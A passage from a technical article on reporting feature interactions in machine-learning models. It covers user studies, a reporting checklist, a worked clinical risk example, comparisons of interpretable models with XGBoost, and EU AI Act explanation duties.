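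Three successes among five people are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Favourable ratings are also weak evidence of comprehension, because people can feel that they understand a plot and still misread it. Kleinau and colleagues cite earlier work in which even meaningless explanations increased trust. The study had no comparison group using another display.

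The view itself may cause part of the difficulty. Because FINCH selects similar real cases, its curves approximate conditional replacement. In an earlier example, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ had a conditional interaction of −1.6. The view would colour that gap as interaction even though the model only adds, so an expert who knew the model was additive would have good reason to be confused.

A case study in the FINCH paper suggests that such displays can mislead even their designers. Kleinau and colleagues conclude that high blood pressure neutralises the protective effect of exercise on diabetes risk. But the curves they describe compare people who exercise with people who exercise and have high blood pressure. Even with no interaction, the two effects would cancel out if exercise lowered the risk by 10 points and high blood pressure raised it by 10. Testing the claim requires a comparison with people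 who have high blood pressure and do not exercise.

None of these studies tested whether interaction scores improve real decisions, and neither did the earlier experiment in which 34 online workers divided credit between fever and cough. None had doctors choose treatments or auditors find faults in a model. The clearest evidence of how people use a model on their own comes from the FINCH sessions, where all five experts kept changing feature values to see the effect on the prediction.

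## Reporting interactions in a safety-relevant model

Readers can judge an interaction score only if they know which choices produced it and which checks the analyst ran. Two published guides cover part of this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that report feature attributions, and Fumagalli and colleagues give four questions for choosing an explanation method. None of the checklist's items mentions interactions, and the four questions cover only the choice of method.

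The procedure below combines both with advice from Molnar and colleagues' paper on common pitfalls and remedies. Steps marked "inferred" in the last column follow from the examples and experiments described so far, but none of the three sources recommends them in that form.

| Step | Failure it prevents | Origin of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the question, including whether it is about the model or the world | Readers mistake a description of a model for a finding about patients | Pitfalls paper; checklist and four questions in part |
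| 2. Name the output scale, index, maximum order, replacement rule and reference population | Two correct scores for one pair seem to contradict each other | Checklist and four questions; index and maximum order inferred |
| 3. Show how the features depend on each other | Readers mistake correlation for interaction, or miss that a score rests on extrapolation | Pitfalls paper; checklist in part |
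| 4. Report how much of the output the chosen order leaves unexplained | Larger interactions hide inside the scores for single features and pairs | Inferred, though the checklist's faithfulness metric comes close |
| 5. Give main effects and interactions together | Readers see an adjustment without the effect it adjusts | Pitfalls paper in part; otherwise inferred |
| 6. Repeat with new background samples and refitted models | An accident of sampling or training looks like a stable result | Pitfalls paper; checklist for sampling only |
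| 7. Change the inputs within realistic ranges and compare the predictions | Readers expect behaviour that the model does not show | Direct queries from Bilodeau and colleagues; realistic values from the pitfalls paper |
| 8. State what was not tested | Readers take silence for a negative result | Checklist in part; otherwise inferred |

### Fixing the question and the method

Molnar and colleagues want analysts to state detailed goals before any analysis, and observe that many still don't. The goal determines, for example, whether a method may evaluate the model on unrealistic combinations of features.

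In a clinical report, a question about the model can sound like a question about patients. A few predictions can show whether the model adds more risk for emergency surgery when albumin is low, but no explanation of the model can show whether emergency surgery is more dangerous for patients with low albumin without evidence about causes.

Fumagalli and colleagues' four questions are whether to explain one prediction or the model's overall behaviour; whether to score single features, groups or interactions; how to replace unknown features; and whether to count higher-order interactions fully, partly or not at all. The answers to the last two can change a result greatly. In a simulation where all features had a correlation of 0.9, conditional replacement gave a pure-noise feature about as large an individual effect as the features in the formula. In a boosted-tree model of California house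 prices, median income had almost no effect by itself but a strong one when all its interactions were counted, particularly those with latitude and longitude.

The fourth question is too coarse for interactions. The answer "partly" applies to n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, although they gave the same pair values of 0, +0.1 and −0.091, respectively, in the earlier task for 11 people. A report therefore has to name the index and its maximum order. The four questions also omit the output scale, which is part of the checklist's first item.

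The checklist also covers what counts as a feature and how the scores were processed before plotting, such as by taking absolute values or applying a threshold. Both details matter for interactions, as the duplicate education columns and the masked surgical heatmap showed.

Most of the specification fits in one line, such as "log-odds of a complication within 30 days, n-Shapley values up to order two, marginal replacement, 1,000 reference patients drawn at random from the 2025 admissions".

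A table of correlations can miss strong dependence between features. If $x_1$ is spread symmetrically around zero and $x_2 = x_1^2$, the correlation is exactly zero although $x_1$ determines $x_2$. Molnar and colleagues recommend adding at least one measure that detects nonlinear dependence, such as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which checks whether cases that are similar on one feature are also similar on the other. For a single reported pair, a count of the real cases with each combination of high and low values is simpler and probably more useful. If one of the four combinations has no cases, the interaction score depends on extrapolation.

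### What the chosen order leaves out

Scores can add up to the prediction exactly and still describe the model badly. In the alarm rule that needs three of five warning signs, both Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values of order two give each sign 0.2 and each pair 0. For a patient with all five signs, the scores add up to the correct output of 1. With two signs, however, they give 0.4 where the rule outputs 0, and with three they give 0.6 where it outputs 1. Over all 32 combinations of signs, the squared errors sum to 3.6 and the squared deviations of the output from its mean sum to 8, so

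$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{3.6}{8} = 0.55$$

An index that satisfies efficiency passes the addition test by construction, so the analyst has to test the scores on partial sets of features and report the R² and how the sets were chosen. There is no agreed threshold for an acceptable R². If the scores up to order two have an R² of 0.55, the model has large interactions that the report doesn't show, and readers should know this before they interpret any pair's score.

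Main effects and interactions belong in the same table or figure, on the same scale. For two yes-or-no factors, the best display is the four predictions, because readers can use them to calculate the interaction on whichever scale they need. For continuous features, Molnar and colleagues recommend plotting individual curves next to the average curve, and using a two-feature plot to show how a particular pair interacts.

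### Repeating the analysis and checking it directly

Molnar and colleagues use a simulation to separate two sources of noise. They trained a random forest on 100 cases with ten features, where the outcome did not depend on the first feature. A single partial dependence curve for that feature does not show its uncertainty. They computed ten more curves for the same forest from new samples, which shows the noise in the calculation. They then computed ten curves from newly trained forests, which also shows how much the model varies. The first kind of repetition is enough for a claim about one deployed model, but a claim about the world requires both.

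The checklist covers noise in the calculation through sample sizes, random seeds and variance estimates. Its stability metrics measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, not when the model is refitted. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists uncertainty from training as an open problem.

The paper's example report for a credit-risk model also overlooks the sampling error from the choice of reference records. It claims "no sampling error" because the algorithm is exact, but the scores are exact only for the 1,000 records used. Another 1,000 would give slightly different scores.

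The number of refits limits what an analyst can claim. If 20 independent refits all give an interaction the same sign, the true share of refits with the opposite sign could still be as high as 14 per cent, because the chance of seeing none in 20 would then be $0.86^{20}$, or about 0.05. Refits to bootstrap samples of one dataset are not fully independent, so they support a somewhat weaker claim.

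Directly measuring the interaction of two features in one fixed context takes only four model evaluations. These should use values that occur in the data. Molnar and colleagues advise against the equally spaced grids that many software packages use by default, because on a skewed feature with outliers, such a grid places many values in the gap where there are no cases. They recommend quantiles or randomly drawn observed values instead. The two values also have to occur together, and the counts from step 3 show whether they do.

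Realistic inputs also matter for the checklist's faithfulness metrics, because several of them delete or replace features and measure how the prediction changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* itself cites evidence that an explanation can score well on such a test only because the model fails on unrealistic inputs.

The last step is to list what the analysis left open. The list should include how many pairs the analyst examined before choosing which to report, which orders and populations the analysis did not cover, and whether anyone tried a simpler model. The checklist has a similar item for known failure modes, but a stated limitation also has to be correct. One limitation stated in the credit example is that its Shapley values understate the joint effect of income and debt-to-income ratio because the two have a correlation of 0.71. The example uses marginal replacement, under which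 correlation alone doesn't cause this, as the sum $x_1 + x_2$ showed earlier.

Developers can manipulate explanations, so when they have an interest in the result, someone independent with access to the model should repeat the main checks.

The procedure leaves out two items on the checklist. The first is a list of the axioms that the method satisfies, which follows from the index and the replacement rule. The second is a test of whether randomising the model's weights changes the explanation. This test is valuable for image heatmaps, because some of them barely depend on what the network has learned. It adds little for interaction scores computed only from a model's outputs, because randomising the weights changes those outputs.

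### A sample report

Imagine a boosted-tree model that predicts complications after surgery. For one patient, the log-odds are −4 with neither low albumin nor emergency surgery, and each factor adds 2, as in the earlier example of output scales. An analyst might write:

> Low albumin and emergency surgery reinforce each other, adding 28 percentage points to this patient's risk of complications.

The arithmetic is right, but many readers would conclude that the model has learned an extra risk from the combination, or even that the combination harms patients in a way the separate factors do not. The model only adds the two factors in log-odds, and the calculation contains no information about causes. The following version corrects this, with invented figures for the checks.

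> This analysis describes the model's predictions, not the causes of complications. With this patient's other predictors unchanged, the predicted 30-day risk is 1.8 per cent with neither low albumin nor emergency surgery, 11.9 per cent with either one alone and 50.0 per cent with both. We report the pure interaction, with "neither factor" as the baseline. Each factor alone adds 10.1 percentage points of risk, and the interaction adds 28.0. In log-odds, each factor adds 2.0 and the interaction is 0.0, so the interaction in risk comes from converting log-odds to probabilities. Of 6,000 reference patients, 4,100 had neither factor, 900 had only low albumin, 700 had only emergency surgery and 300 had both. The interaction in log-odds ranged from −0.3 to 0.4 among the 300 patients with both factors, and from −0.5 to 0.6 for this patient across 20 models refitted to bootstrap samples. We chose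 the pair before computing any scores. We did not examine other pairs, data from other hospitals or the effect of treating either condition.

The report gives the range of interaction scores across the 300 patients instead of an R². If the joint effect of the two factors depended on a third predictor, the scores would vary from patient to patient, and a wide range would mean that one patient's score is a poor guide to the others. The report doesn't need repeated background samples, because it keeps the other predictors at each patient's own values.

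The report gives both scales because the log-odds alone would not show a difference that matters for ward staffing. For 100 patients like this one with both factors, the model predicts 50 complications, while adding the two separate increases to the starting risk would give only 22.

A short paper can move the counts and refits to a supplement. The output scale and the four predictions should stay next to the claim, because readers need them to tell a misleading claim from a correct one.

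### Fitting a model with explicit interactions instead

For some applications, it is better to fit a model with a few explicit interactions that a report can list in full. The usual choice is an additive model with selected pairwise terms. Another option is the CALM described earlier, which gives a feature separate curves for different groups of cases. Analysts don't need a post-hoc method to find out which features such a model combines, although they do need to purify pairwise terms to make the split between main effects and interactions unique.

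Molnar and colleagues recommend starting with simple models and moving to a complex one only if the gain in performance is significant and relevant. They cite a study in which simple models often reached more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones across a public collection of datasets. In other cited studies, logistic regression did as well as more complex models at predicting abnormal fetal growth, and as well as one boosting method at predicting heart disease. These results are all several years old. Molnar and colleagues chose them to counter the belief that complex models always perform better, so they do not show how often a simple model is enough.

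*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* compares CALMs with additive models, pairwise models and XGBoost on 24 public datasets. A difference between two models counts only if it exceeds the larger of their standard deviations across five test folds.

| | Regression, 14 datasets | Classification, 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost better than the additive model | 12 | 5 |
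| CALM better than / level with / worse than the additive model | 8 / 6 / 0 | 3 / 7 / 0 |
| CALM better than / level with / worse than the pairwise model | 1 / 5 / 8 | 0 / 7 / 3 |
| CALM at least level with / worse than XGBoost | 3 / 11 | 6 / 4 |

On half of the classification datasets, XGBoost had no advantage over the additive model, so a report on those data would not have needed to include interactions. In regression, however, XGBoost was better on 12 of 14 datasets, and on those 12, the CALM closed a median of only 37 per cent of the gap. Allowing more splits raised this to 49 per cent but roughly doubled the number of interactions a reader has to follow. The pairwise model was often more accurate than the CALM, but it used about 14 or 15 two-feature surfaces per dataset, while the CALM added about eight curves to an additive model.

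These comparisons may understate how much accuracy is lost by using a simpler model, because nobody tuned XGBoost for the individual datasets. Two models with about the same average accuracy can also differ in ways that matter for safety. For example, one could miss a number of high-risk patients that the other identifies.

Explicit interactions can also be unstable. Across five refits, each on 80 per cent of the data, the CALM method made the same decision every time about whether to split a feature's curve for 77 per cent of 376 features. For 71 per cent, it chose the same complete set of splitting features every time, or none every time. These figures somewhat overstate stability because any two training sets share three quarters of their cases, and "no split" counts as agreement even though the method considers splits for only about half of the features in each fit.

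Printing an interaction also doesn't guarantee that people can read it. In an online study, 25 participants answered questions about how a bicycle-rental prediction changes with the hour of the day. They answered 54 per cent correctly from the CALM's curves and 34 per cent from the pairwise model's curve and heatmaps. The 13 participants who rated themselves as advanced or expert did no better with the heatmaps, at 31 per cent. All participants saw the two displays in the same order, so practice may explain some of the difference, and the questions suited curves well. Still, the low score with heatmaps is a good reason to print example predictions next to any pairwise surface.

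The evidence suggests fitting an additive model, a model with a limited number of interactions and an unrestricted model to the same training data. The analyst then compares them on new cases, using a measure that reflects the harm at stake, such as the number of high-risk patients missed at a fixed number of alarms. If the additive model performs within a preset margin of the unrestricted one, the analyst can use it and has no interactions to report on its own scale. If the additive model falls outside the margin but the limited model is within it, the report can list the limited model's interactions. If the unrestricted model is clearly better than both, using a simpler model could harm people, and the full procedure above is worth the effort. This comparison suits tables of named features. For text and images, a short list of interactions between single words or pixels is unlikely to describe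 an accurate model.

### Legal and professional duties

Teams that publish a clinical prediction model also have a professional guideline, TRIPOD+AI, for reporting how they developed and evaluated the model. The procedure above supplements that guideline.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements, including on transparency, for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review names medical devices as an example of such products, so the later date will probably cover many clinical risk models.

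Two other provisions of the amendment could affect a hospital. The European Commission can limit some of the requirements for AI in regulated products where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. A system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

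Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the organisation using the system based the decision on its output, the system is a high-risk one listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover critical infrastructure systems, or clinical models that count as high-risk only because they are medical devices.

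The amendment did not postpone Article 86 itself. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the current text on application dates, which keeps the general date of 2 August 2026 and makes no exception for Article 86. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply to Annex III only from December 2027, so it is unclear what practical effect the right has before then.

Article 86 does not mention interactions, main effects or any explanation method, but an explanation that leaves out an interaction could still fail to be meaningful. Suppose a lender's model gives the same probabilities as the surgical one, and the lender rejects anyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds 30 per cent. An applicant with only one of the two factors gets the loan, but an applicant with both does not. A rejection letter that named only one factor as the reason would be incomplete, because that factor alone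 would not have led to a rejection. The lender should also tell the applicant in the letter that it would have approved the loan if either factor had been absent.
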